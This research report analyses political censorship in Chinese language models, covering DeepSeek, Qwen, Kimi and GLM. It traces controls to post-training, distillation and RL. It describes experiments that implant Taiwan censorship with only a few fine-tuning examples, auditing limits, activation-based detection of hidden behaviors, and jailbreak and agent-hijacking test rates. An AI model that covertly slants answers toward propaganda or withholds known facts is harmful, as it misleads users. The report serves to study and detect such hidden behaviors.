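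Research on distillation also suggests that the data contained examples about political subjects. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teacher models to refuse whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. Students trained on these teachers' text picked up little of the behavior, and how much they picked up depended strongly on their exposure to the trigger. In *Imprinting* (2026), by contrast, a teacher's general willingness to accept harmful requests passed to students through data containing no harmful requests or refusals. The first result seems more relevant here because refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square is closer to a triggered behavior than to a general disposition.

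### Why the rates differ so much

The results for the 70-billion-parameter model differ too much to be due to chance. A model that refuses 0.15 percent of requests would almost never refuse three out of six, let alone on topic after topic. The tests must have differed in some way that affected how often the model refused.

Naseh and colleagues asked only in English, mostly using posts from Reddit and Twitter, whereas Rager and colleagues wrote their instructions in Chinese whenever a topic was in Chinese. Rager and colleagues also started their search from topics the model listed as forbidden, so it concentrated on the most sensitive subjects. They counted the kinds of topic the model refuses, and that number can be high even if the model answers most ordinary questions about China.

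The most likely cause of the low rates, though, is the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's question. In *Steering the CensorShip*, the template ended with the marker that opens the reasoning section, so the model could close that section immediately. DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after the marker to make the model reason. Naseh and colleagues don't specify which template they used for the distilled models. If their software added the line break, it would have suppressed the behavior they were looking for.

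Their experiment on R1 shows how large this effect can be. They started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking" and repeated the phrase until R1 began to reason. R1 then answered 97.86 percent of the questions it had previously censored. It still censored 215 responses, and 202 of these contained reasoning followed by a refusal or slogan, as did most of the distilled models' censored responses.

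So R1's rate on these questions fell from 100 percent to 2.1 percent once it had to reason. If the distilled models also had to reason, their 0.15 to 0.30 percent should be compared with that 2.1 percent. R1's rate would still be at least seven times theirs, so the final RL may have had an effect, but the gap would no longer suggest that the SFT data was almost free of political examples.

This also weakens the objection that the final RL would have had too few slogans to strengthen. If Dev3 had given slogans in just a tenth of its answers to sensitive questions, about four in five groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one.

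### Thirty examples about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues also tested how many censored examples it takes to produce a censored model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, on a public set of 1,000 reasoning examples. In separate runs, they added 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 questions about Taiwan, each paired with R1's template answer, without reasoning. They trained for five passes over the data in each run.

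They then asked each model 200 other questions about Taiwan and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The model with ten added examples censored 82 percent of its answers, and the one with 30 censored 191 of the 200, or 95.5 percent.

Choosing the ten examples to cover different aspects of Taiwan made little difference, with a rate of 84.5 percent. Replacing the ten template answers with one fixed refusal raised the rate to 98.5 percent, higher than with 30 template answers. The researchers suggest that a single repeated sentence is easier to memorize. If so, ease of teaching can't be why R1 mostly gives slogans, and the Chinese assessment's limit on refusals remains a better explanation.

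The censorship also spread to subjects that the added examples didn't cover. The researchers tested 200 questions from ten other sensitive categories, and the models censored more of them as the number of Taiwan examples rose. The models also increasingly skipped their reasoning on biology, chemistry and physics questions, but they still gave answers, and those weren't necessarily wrong.

Standard benchmarks showed little of this. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

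| Censored examples added | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 16.7 | 33.8 | 77.0 |
| 0 | 16.7 | 41.9 | 84.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 41.9 | 81.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 46.0 | 82.2 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 44.9 | 81.0 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 43.0 | 82.8 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 43.4 | 81.2 |

The models solved between three and seven of the 30 AIME problems, and differences that small don't mean much. Every model trained with added examples did somewhat worse on MATH-500 than the one trained without any, but the model with one example scored lower than the model with 20. The researchers report only one score for each number of examples, so the uncensored model may have scored higher by chance. A developer who looked only at these scores would have no reason to suspect that the model had learned to censor.

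The experiment probably makes censorship look easier to teach than it is in a full-scale model. The 1,000 ordinary examples were reasoning problems, so the Taiwan examples were perhaps the only ones that showed the model how to handle a political question. It could have learned to give a slogan whenever a question sounded like a social media post about China, which would also explain the spread to other topics. DeepSeek's data included many ordinary factual questions that would work against such a broad habit. Alibaba had already trained the starting model as a chat assistant, so the Taiwan examples may also have strengthened an existing tendency. Repeating the experiment on a Llama model would help show whether they did.

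### Finding a few examples among 800,000

Thirty examples made up 2.9 percent of the training set in the Taiwan experiment. The same share of DeepSeek's 804,745 examples would be about 23,400. But if the number of examples matters more than their share, 30 might also be enough in DeepSeek's set, where they would make up less than 0.004 percent of the data. The researchers always used the same 1,000 ordinary examples, so their results can't show whether the number or the share matters more.

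Even a generous number of censorship examples could be a small part of a developer's data. Thirty examples on each of the 96 topics in the R1dacted study would total 2,880, or 1.6 percent of DeepSeek's 177,812 general examples. A developer might need far fewer because censorship spreads between topics.

An auditor who read 1,000 of the general examples at random would probably find about 16 of those 2,880. If there were only 30 of them, the chance of finding even one would be about 16 percent, and the auditor would have to read about 17,000 examples to raise it to 95 percent. Searching for words such as "Taiwan" would be much faster, but it requires access to the data.

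A developer might not know that its training data contains such examples. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher model that can recite its training data exposes any student trained on its outputs to that data. V3 could have passed its stock political replies into R1's data this way, even if DeepSeek didn't copy them on purpose.

Without the training data, an auditor can only infer which topics a model was trained to avoid from what it refuses. This is unreliable because censorship can spread to topics that weren't in the training data. A list of forbidden topics like the one Rager and colleagues extracted from the distilled model may therefore be much longer than the list of topics the developer trained it to avoid.

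## DeepSeek's later releases on the same base model

Outsiders can't read DeepSeek's training data, but they can compare its successive releases. In 2025 the company updated both V3 and R1 without repeating the pretraining. If an update answers with more slogans than its predecessor when both are run the same way, the cause must be post-training.

DeepSeek built its newest models on the same V3 base, according to Colville in *_China_Chatbot_22*, a June 2025 newsletter on Chinese AI. The series includes V3 and its March 2025 update, V3-0324, as well as R1 and its 28 May update, R1-0528. DeepSeek credited R1-0528's gains to "improved post-training methods".

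Later models don't allow such a clean comparison. For V3.1, released in August 2025, DeepSeek continued V3-Base's pretraining on another 840 billion tokens, about 6 percent of the original amount, so that the model could handle longer texts. V3.2, released in December, builds on V3.1 with further training. According to Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?*, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. This is more than twice as many as R1, so V4-Pro must have a different base.

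### Fifty questions in Chinese

SpeechMap.ai's test of V3 and R1 also covered the updates. The nonprofit asked its 50 questions in Chinese, English and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. Its AI judge called an answer complete if it contained enough information to answer the question. The percentages that the China Media Project took from the Chinese results convert to these counts:

| Model | Released | Complete answers in Chinese |
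|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| R1 | January 2025 | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 1 of 50 (2%) |

V3 here is the released chat model, so all three models had been through post-training. V3-0324 was more evasive than the original V3, but the article includes no figure for it.

If R1-0528 were as likely as R1 to give a complete answer, a fall from 15 complete answers to one would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The fall from 26 to 15 could more easily be due to chance. Colville would discount even R1-0528's one complete answer, because the question asked for a satirical take on China's social credit system, which he doesn't consider very sensitive.

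The style of the answers changed too. When the China Media Project asked the original R1 about territorial disputes in the South China Sea, the model gave a detailed answer that leaned slightly toward the official view. R1-0528 began by declaring that China's claims have a sound basis in history and law, then praised the country's peaceful approach.

In Chinese, R1-0528 also gave official statements on subjects that have little to do with China. Asked about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, it replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States, but in English it explained the dispute in detail. The China Media Project found similar differences between its Chinese and English answers on Boris Johnson's time in office, the Israel–Gaza conflict and freedom of expression in India. DeepSeek may not have trained the model on any of these subjects,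 since censorship can spread to other topics, as it did in the Taiwan experiment.

Neither article names the host that ran the models. A service filter couldn't have written the slogans, but the host's settings are harder to rule out as a cause, because R1 censors far less when it has to reason first. If SpeechMap's host made R1 reason first but not R1-0528, that difference caused part of the fall between the two models.

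Colville also reports that R1-Zero, which had no SFT or safety RL, answered every politically sensitive question about China openly. He concludes from SpeechMap's data that post-training was the main cause of the restrictions. If R1-Zero did this in Chinese, nothing in V3-Base prevented complete answers. But he doesn't give the number of questions, the language or the host, so someone should repeat the test. R1-Zero's answers could also have been complete but one-sided, if it picked up a slant from its pretraining text.

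### Why English moved the other way

In English, R1-0528 gave slightly more complete answers than the original R1. But SpeechMap itself called R1-0528 the DeepSeek model most censored on criticism of the Chinese government.

Both can be true if SpeechMap was judging the model across languages. R1-0528 gave 14 fewer complete answers in Chinese, and Colville describes a dramatic fall in Finnish. A slight rise in English would not offset those losses. The two statements may also refer to different prompts, because SpeechMap says its main evaluation tests requests to write contentious speech. A model could answer more requests in English to explain a policy while refusing more requests to write an essay attacking it.

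The rise in English may not be real. Colville gives no count for it, and one answer in 50 is two percentage points. Labels can also depend on the AI judge. When SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with another judge and reclassified 569,000 answers, about 5 percent of the labels changed, mostly between "complete" and "evasive". At that rate, two or three labels in a set of 50 would change. SpeechMap's overall share of complete answers moved by only 0.14 points because most of the changes canceled out, but they are less likely to do so in a small set. Errors of this size could explain a slight rise in English, but not the loss of 14 answers in Chinese.

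Even without a rise, the gap between the languages needs an explanation. Colville suggests that DeepSeek may want to attract Western users, who are used to freer information. The fall in Finnish is harder to explain this way, because few people in China ask questions in Finnish, so DeepSeek had no obvious reason to restrict it. The new controls may have carried over from Chinese to Finnish during training, while ordinary English examples kept the English answers open. This would fit how R1's slogans carried over to Korean and Farsi.

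Even in English, both versions of R1 claimed that Arunachal Pradesh, a state administered by India, has been part of China since ancient times.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025, it compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

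That announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so CAISI was hardly neutral between the two countries. It had less reason, though, to favor one DeepSeek model over another. In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had also tested the original R1, so this finding supports SpeechMap's ranking with different questions and a different scoring method.

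CAISI's score is the average percentage of listed Party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. R1-0528 scored about 26 percent in Chinese. This score is consistent with SpeechMap's finding that 98 percent of R1-0528's Chinese answers were incomplete. For example, if CAISI checked an answer about Tibet for eight talking points, a slogan containing two of them would score 25 percent, even if it contained no useful information.

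V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 percent of its English responses and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. These figures come from the September evaluation. CAISI used more questions and talking points in December, so the 12 and 26 percent figures aren't directly comparable. But NIST's statement about R1-0528 implies that V3.1 was less censored, so DeepSeek's models did not become stricter with every release.

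The reason for V3.1's lower score is unclear. DeepSeek had changed both the pretraining and the post-training, and V3.1 can answer with or without reasoning first. That choice can change a model's score considerably. On SpeechMap, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2 percent with reasoning and 62.6 percent without.

### DeepSeek's models in 2026

The fullest measurement of V3.2 concerns other countries' politics. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, reports the model's answers to the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan, on topics from cuisine to human rights. The researcher sent the questions through OpenRouter in April 2026, first in English and then in Chinese. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far unnecessary material about China had displaced the country in question.

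On the ten most sensitive topics, 35 percent of V3.2's answers in English and 75 percent of its answers in Chinese scored 2 or 3. The rate across all 40 topics was lower because answers about subjects such as food and geography were unproblematic for the 36 countries. The subject of a question affected the score more than the country did. V3.2 included official Chinese positions even in answers about human rights in Estonia or press freedom in the United States.

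This looks like a more extensive version of what the China Media Project saw when it asked R1-0528 about Harvard. Official statements appeared in answers about foreign politics, and more often in Chinese. But nobody asked the earlier models the CEIAS questions, so the results don't show whether V3.2 was stricter than R1-0528.

CEIAS cautions that OpenRouter uses several providers, which may add system prompts or run altered versions of a model. An independent provider would have little reason to add Party slogans. But if OpenRouter sent the questions to DeepSeek's own API, a system prompt could have contributed to the answers. Asking a private copy of V3.2 the same questions would settle this.

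There is less evidence on V4. Ozerov found in 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but because V4 has a new base model, comparing it with V3.2 can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) evaluates a version whose name suggests an update from 13 August. If that version shares a base with the earlier V4 preview, the two can be compared in the same way as R1 and R1-0528, which might separate these effects.

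Such a test should also include American models. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, from July 2026, found that models from DeepSeek and four American companies were less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. Some reluctance to criticize China's government may therefore have causes other than Chinese rules.

### Whether government attention was the cause

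The China Media Project thinks success brought DeepSeek closer government supervision. The company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025 and attended a symposium that Xi Jinping chaired in mid-February. By the end of that month, 72 local governments were adapting DeepSeek's model for their services. DeepSeek released V3-0324 a few weeks later and R1-0528 two months after that.

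Attention that followed R1's success could have affected the two updates, but it can't explain why the original R1 gave 11 fewer complete answers than V3. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Liang met Li, so it had finished training the model by then.

Other evidence for the theory is thin. In a report on its plans for 2025, the CAC used DeepSeek as an example of the new risks of AI. This shows that the regulator was watching the company, but not that it asked for stricter answers. DeepSeek also said that R1-0528 would be important for specialized industry models, which Colville expects the government and state-owned companies to use. Such customers could have given DeepSeek a commercial reason to make the model stricter without an official order. Neither article cites such an order or an account from inside the company.

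Results from other models also count against a simple link between fame and control. V3.1 was less censored than R1-0528, although there is no sign that officials had lost interest in DeepSeek by August. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as R1-0528, yet NIST found that it had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1. In support of the link, the China Media Project cites Manus, a less successful AI agent from a Chinese company, whose international version discussed Tiananmen freely. But an agent can run on another company's model, so its answers may be weak evidence of how Chinese developers train their own.

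Another possibility is that DeepSeek gave harmlessness more weight in R1-0528's training, which would have strengthened political and ordinary safety controls together. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in CAISI's tests of hijacking, where hidden instructions take over an AI agent, and jailbreaking, where a user gets around a model's safeguards. But its ordinary controls were still weak. NIST reports that with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

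General caution alone would not teach a model Party slogans, but R1 could already produce them. SpeechMap notes that RL for reasoning can skew a model's other behavior if developers don't monitor it. More RL could have made the slogans more frequent without anyone at DeepSeek deciding to make R1-0528 stricter about politics. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the English answers, which stayed about as open as before.

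## Qwen from base model to chat model and across generations

Few outsiders have the hardware to run DeepSeek's V3-Base, and nobody appears to have published usable counts of its political answers. Alibaba makes the comparison easier by publishing both the base and chat versions of many Qwen models, and those with seven to nine billion parameters can run on a single graphics card. The two versions of each model differ only in their post-training.

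### What Alibaba discloses about the training

Alibaba's 2024 technical report on Qwen2.5 describes three steps of post-training. The company first fine-tuned the base models on more than a million examples. It then trained them to prefer the better answer in each of about 150,000 pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. Finally, it used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1.

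The report describes SFT examples for mathematics, programming, long texts and several other skills, but has no category for safety or politics. The rewards in the RL step required answers to be harmless and free of bias, including political bias. Alibaba doesn't explain how it applied the political-bias criterion to China. Depending on who was judging, either a slogan about Taiwan or a history of its independence movement could have counted as biased.

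According to the 2025 Qwen3 report, Alibaba labeled more than 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text for qualities such as educational value, subject and safety, and used the labels to choose its mix of data. The report doesn't define "safety", so it's unclear whether the label covers political content. But Alibaba could have used such labels to keep political content out of the base model.

The smaller Qwen3 chat models learned largely from the outputs of larger ones. They could have acquired political behavior this way without any political examples of their own, much as R1's distilled models may have inherited theirs from V3.

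### What a Qwen base model writes about Tiananmen

News Anarchist's *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights* (2026) summarizes a comparison of Qwen3.5-9B-Base with its chat version. When continuing plain text, the base model gave accurate accounts of the Tiananmen massacre, Tank Man and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The chat version answered a question about Tiananmen Square with a stock reply that its main function as an AI assistant is to provide help.

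If that result holds up, pretraining had left the facts in the model and post-training trained it to withhold them. The result comes from a secondhand summary, though, and all three subjects are famous abroad. A base model's training data probably included uncensored English accounts of them, even if its Chinese text contained none. The result is weaker evidence about subjects such as a local protest or a purged official, for which most of the original sources are in Chinese and censors may have deleted them.

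### Training the base model to imitate the chat model

Questioning a model tests only the subjects the tester thinks of. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) instead compares activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes a prompt. The researchers trained a base model to imitate its chat version on harmless text, then looked for subjects on which the imitation failed.

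For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers gave the chat model roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt. They then fine-tuned the base model to match those activations as closely as possible on the same prompts, and used the resulting model as the reference. This training used no examples of censorship, and neither model had to write an answer.

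Next, they ran both models on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one subject. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing which hidden behaviors the researchers were looking for, although they specified a few of the groups themselves. For each prompt x, they added up the distance between the two models' activations h over all layers l:

s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(chat, x)‖

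A second version of the score compared only the direction of the activations and ignored their size. A high score on either means that the chat model processes the prompt in a way that the base model didn't pick up from the harmless text. The researchers then measured how unusual each group was:

z = (group's average score − average for harmless prompts) / standard deviation for harmless prompts

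The group on politically sensitive Chinese topics had a z of 4.3 by distance and 5.0 by direction. In the appendix, the researchers rank it first of the 518 groups, but the ranking scores in their main results place it second by distance and seventh by direction. Its exact rank is therefore unclear, but it was near the top on both measures.

They still call the signal modest. They had also trained four hidden behaviors into copies of Qwen2.5, such as quoting Voldemort to anyone who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. For comparison, prompts that set off these behaviors had z values between 7 and 204, depending on the direction.

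### The Llama-2 control and the limits of the method

Any chat training might change how a model handles politics, so the researchers repeated the procedure with the base and chat versions of Llama-2. In that comparison, the prompts on Chinese topics scored below the average for harmless prompts. Something particular to Alibaba's post-training therefore probably caused the spike in Qwen2.5.

However, one control pair can't show how unusual such a spike is. Meta trained Llama-2, a 2023 model, mostly on English text and had little reason to give it many examples about Chinese politics. A model trained to give candid answers on the subject would be a useful second control, because it might spike too.

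The activations also don't show what the chat model then writes. Chinese assessments require a model to refuse some political questions and answer others, so Alibaba had reason to train Qwen on examples of both. Either kind of example could make the chat model differ from its base.

The method also cannot rule out a slant from pretraining. If the pretraining text left out an event, the base and chat models would share the gap, and their activations could match well. The test is therefore good at finding what post-training added, but it can detect almost nothing that was there before.

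The evidence for DeepSeek's older 7B model is much weaker. The group on Chinese topics had a z-score of 1.76 by distance and 0.85 by direction, and no relevant group reached the top ten on either measure. The appendix places the group in the top 5 percent, or roughly the top 26 groups, but only the distance score passes the researchers' threshold of 1.645 for that range.

It is also unclear which DeepSeek models the researchers compared. The appendix names only the base model, deepseek-llm-7b-base, and presents it as the model under suspicion. If they tested the base model, a spike couldn't show what DeepSeek's chat training had added. The model is also far smaller than V3-Base and predates it, so the result provides very little evidence about R1.

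The researchers contradict themselves about intent. They write in the appendix that the Qwen result gives "high confidence" that Alibaba deliberately trained the behavior into the model, but in their limitations they say that such a comparison can't establish intent. The limitation is right, because deliberate training on political examples might look the same in the activations as the smaller effect of a general safety rule or of answers copied from an earlier model.

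### Fewer refusals and more official positions

Greg Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, published in March 2026, compares successive generations of Qwen and shows how the controls have changed. His tests included Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and two Qwen3.5 models, with four and nine billion parameters.

Frank wrote 32 English prompts about eight subjects sensitive to the Communist Party, with four prompts per subject ranging from neutral to provocative. He paired each prompt with a similar one about another country, matching Tiananmen with Kent State, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970, and Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. He also wrote 16 of the harsher prompts in Chinese.

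The pairs help separate political control from a general tendency to refuse hostile questions. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the prompt about China but not its counterpart. Frank dropped the other three from that comparison. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 English prompts neutrally, so the wording alone didn't force a model to refuse.

Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the answers for narrative steering. A neutral, factual answer got 1, an answer with a noticeable Party perspective and some facts got 3, and one that repeated Party talking points and denied established facts got 5. Refusals got 0, and Frank left them out of the averages.

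Over three generations of Qwen, refusals fell from 25 percent to zero, while steering rose to the top of the scale. By Frank's measure, the models had begun to answer with propaganda instead of refusing. A tester who counted only refusals would miss this change and conclude that Alibaba had removed the controls. Users might be worse off, because a refusal makes it obvious that something is missing.

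The sample is small. If the percentages refer to the 32 English prompts, refusals fell from eight to none, which would seldom happen by chance. If they refer to the 16 Chinese prompts, refusals fell from four to none, which chance could more easily explain. Small samples can mislead, as Frank found when he screened 46 models. With eight prompts per condition, discrimination against questions about China seemed widespread, but with 32 it was concentrated in a few Chinese models.

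Leaving refusals out of the average could also create some of the rise in steering. Suppose an older model refuses eight of 32 questions and averages 3 on the other 24. If its successor repeats those 24 answers and responds to the other eight with slogans that score 5, the average rises to 3.5. But the average can't reach the top of the scale unless the other answers also become more slanted.

The judge is a larger source of doubt. On a related task with eight categories, AI judges and a human agreed on only 54 to 57 percent of answers, and the AI judges found political evasion two to three times as often as the human did. Frank therefore treats the steering scores as rough rankings. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, because a judge that was equally strict with every generation wouldn't create a trend by itself.

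The trend also cannot show which training stage was responsible for it. Alibaba repeated both pretraining and post-training for each generation, and Qwen3 introduced an optional reasoning mode. That mode could affect Qwen's answers, as it did R1's. Comparing each generation's chat model with its own base would help separate these causes.

### What QwQ-32B's 13 refusals leave out

QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that Alibaba built from Qwen2.5, seems almost uncensored in the R1dacted study. Run locally, it clearly refused 13 of the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, or 0.13 percent.

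But that figure covers clear refusals and probably leaves out template answers. R1 gave only about 270 refusals, so it would look fairly open too by that measure. QwQ's 13 is still far lower, but it doesn't show how often the model repeated the official position.

Reasoning may account for much of that gap too. Alibaba recommends starting QwQ's output in a way that makes it reason before answering. R1 also censored few of these questions when it had to reason first. Someone would need to score QwQ's answers for slogans and omissions before treating the model as evidence that Alibaba's models were free of political controls in early 2025.

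### Qwen3 in Chinese, English and Finnish

SpeechMap tested Qwen3 soon after its release in the spring of 2025, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) summarizes the results. On topics critical of China, the open-weight models were broadly censored:

| Language of the question | Censorship of Qwen3's open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Chinese | Most thorough |
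| English | Present |
| Finnish | Only in some cases, and less consistent |

The Finnish result is the most useful for locating the controls. If Qwen3 had never learned the facts, asking in Finnish shouldn't have helped. Because it answered more fully in Finnish than in Chinese, it more likely has the information and has learned to withhold it in certain languages. This would happen if Alibaba's political training examples were mostly in Chinese and English and their effect only partly carried over to Finnish. R1-0528 was different because it gave far fewer complete answers in Finnish as well.

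Post-training may not fully explain why models refuse more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models, and every model refused more often in Chinese. Something the models share, perhaps the Chinese text they were trained on, may contribute. However, refusal rates differed more between Chinese and foreign models than between the two languages, so the developer mattered more than the language.

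SpeechMap's results concern topics critical of China, but Qwen3's slant may be broader. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that the China Media Project asked the model about China's international reputation and got it to describe the guidelines it was following. According to Qwen3's description, the answer should be "positive and constructive", focus on China's achievements and avoid negative statements, while answers about other countries would be neutral and objective.

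A model's description of its own rules is weak evidence, because the model can invent plausible-sounding rules. Its ordinary answers are stronger evidence. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) concludes that Alibaba trained Qwen3 not only to refuse sensitive questions but also to give positive information about anything related to China. This fits the rise in steering that Frank measured.

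### The tests of autumn 2026

The controls were still strong in the newer Qwen models. In October 2026, Interpretic AI, a company that had edited Qwen3.8-27B to remove its censorship, published a test of the original model. The test used Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, and an AI judge marked the answers to 98 of the 113 politically sensitive questions (87 percent) as censored.

That month Hirundo, which also had an edited model to promote, tested Alibaba's programming model, Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo's judge found censorship, bias or propaganda in 46.6 percent of the answers to 500 questions. If that figure is roughly right, Alibaba's political controls extend to models that few people would use to ask about politics. Alibaba may have reused general chat examples when it trained the programming model.

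Both companies had a commercial reason to make the originals look heavily censored. As *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* points out, Interpretic doesn't name its judge or say whether a person checked the labels, and nobody had independently repeated either test by 1 November. The two rates also can't show that Qwen3.8 is stricter than Qwen3-Coder, because the tests used different questions and definitions of censorship.

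Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a larger benchmark of 967 sensitive topics on 28 September. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 percent of cases. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

Four days later, CBS News reported that new research had found China-friendly narratives and censorship in Qwen, which it said people had downloaded more than three billion times. Given the timing, that research may have been Aleph Alpha's benchmark. Hirundo's figures came out almost three weeks after the CBS report, but they could also have been the source, since journalists sometimes see research before publication. Because the source is uncertain, the report shouldn't count as independent confirmation of either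 test.

CBS also says in its summary of the story that Qwen "has no memory of Tiananmen Square". That is probably wrong about the model's weights, since Qwen3.5's base model could describe the massacre and Qwen3's chat models occasionally gave Casademunt and colleagues truthful answers about it.

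## Kimi and GLM compared with DeepSeek and Qwen

Alibaba's newer Qwen models mostly repeat official positions, while DeepSeek's latest models still refuse often. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which makes GLM, offer their services under the same Chinese rules. If those rules alone determined which controls companies train into their models, all four companies' models should restrict the same subjects in the same way.

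### Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages

CAISI tested Moonshot's reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release. NIST reports that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the listed Party talking points in Chinese, roughly the same share as R1-0528. It agreed with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

A service filter can't write talking points, so they must have come from the model, perhaps with the help of a system prompt. NIST doesn't say whether CAISI ran downloaded weights or used Moonshot's service. CAISI's later practice makes downloaded weights more likely. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it ran GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model on its own servers and warned that the companies' APIs might give different results.

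Kimi's low English score doesn't prove that its English answers were candid, because a refusal contains no talking points and a model that refused everything would presumably score close to zero. Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, which screened 46 models, offers some evidence that Kimi is candid. On 32 pairs of matching questions, Kimi K2 censored those about China only 9 percentage points more often than those about other countries, a difference of about three questions.

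Kimi's gap was 88 points in an earlier round with eight pairs. Frank attributes such swings to small samples, but a model with a true gap of 9 points would almost never show a difference of seven censored questions across eight pairs. Something else probably changed between the rounds, such as the mix of questions or the provider OpenRouter used, so the 9-point figure is only rough.

*Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency with case studies of Kimi K2 and Qwen, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. A filter on Moonshot's servers couldn't cause that problem.

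### Helping with a petition

Kimi can be fairly open when it answers questions in English and still refuse to help with political activity in China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested models with requests for help with lawful, nonviolent activities, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Kimi K2.6 wrote a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

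The researchers sent the same English requests to Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8 Max, DeepSeek and Doubao. Together, the models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those set in a fictional place.

Four American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, so Chinese rules may not explain the whole gap. A model might refuse because organizing a petition in Beijing could get the user arrested, and Chinese models may have learned some of the same caution. But that doesn't easily explain why the four Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to mobilize people in support of a government, but 42 percent of requests that merely criticized one.

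These rates reflect the behavior of both the weights and the services, because the researchers counted a platform's content block as a refusal. Moonshot's website made heavy use of such blocks in 2025. But Kimi's reply about the Chinese petition was a written answer that discussed citizens' rights, so it most likely came from the model.

Kimi's political caution also doesn't seem to extend to risky requests in general. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the newer Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop software exploits.

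### Two GLM models that behave differently

Zhipu's smaller models are easier to test without a hosted service. Frank asked several small open-weight models pointed questions in Chinese about subjects sensitive to the Party. Two people coded 32 answers from each of four models, and an AI judge scored the models' steering from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). The human coders could put an answer in more than one category. A dash means they didn't review that model's answers.

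| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 4.33 |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 3.54 |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 1.08 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | – | – | – | – | 3.75 |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 1.83 |

Zhipu's GLM-4-9B answered most of the questions accurately and refused most of the rest. Its steering score was even lower than Microsoft's model's. The human coders agreed well on what was propaganda, so the contrast with Qwen doesn't depend on the AI judge. But the two propaganda-heavy models aren't independent, because DeepSeek built its distilled 7B model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The table therefore compares Zhipu mainly with Alibaba.

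The difference between GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 is more useful for locating the controls. According to Frank, the two models have the same architecture but differ in their post-training, which for GLM-Z1 included reinforcement learning for reasoning. GLM-Z1 accurately answered all 32 of his English questions about China. In Chinese, it refused to answer questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, and its other answers were far more slanted than GLM-4's.

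If the two models also share their pretraining, this difference must come from post-training. Zhipu may not have intended it, since RL for reasoning can change other behavior too. But GLM-Z1's English answers show that its weights contained the facts it left out in Chinese.

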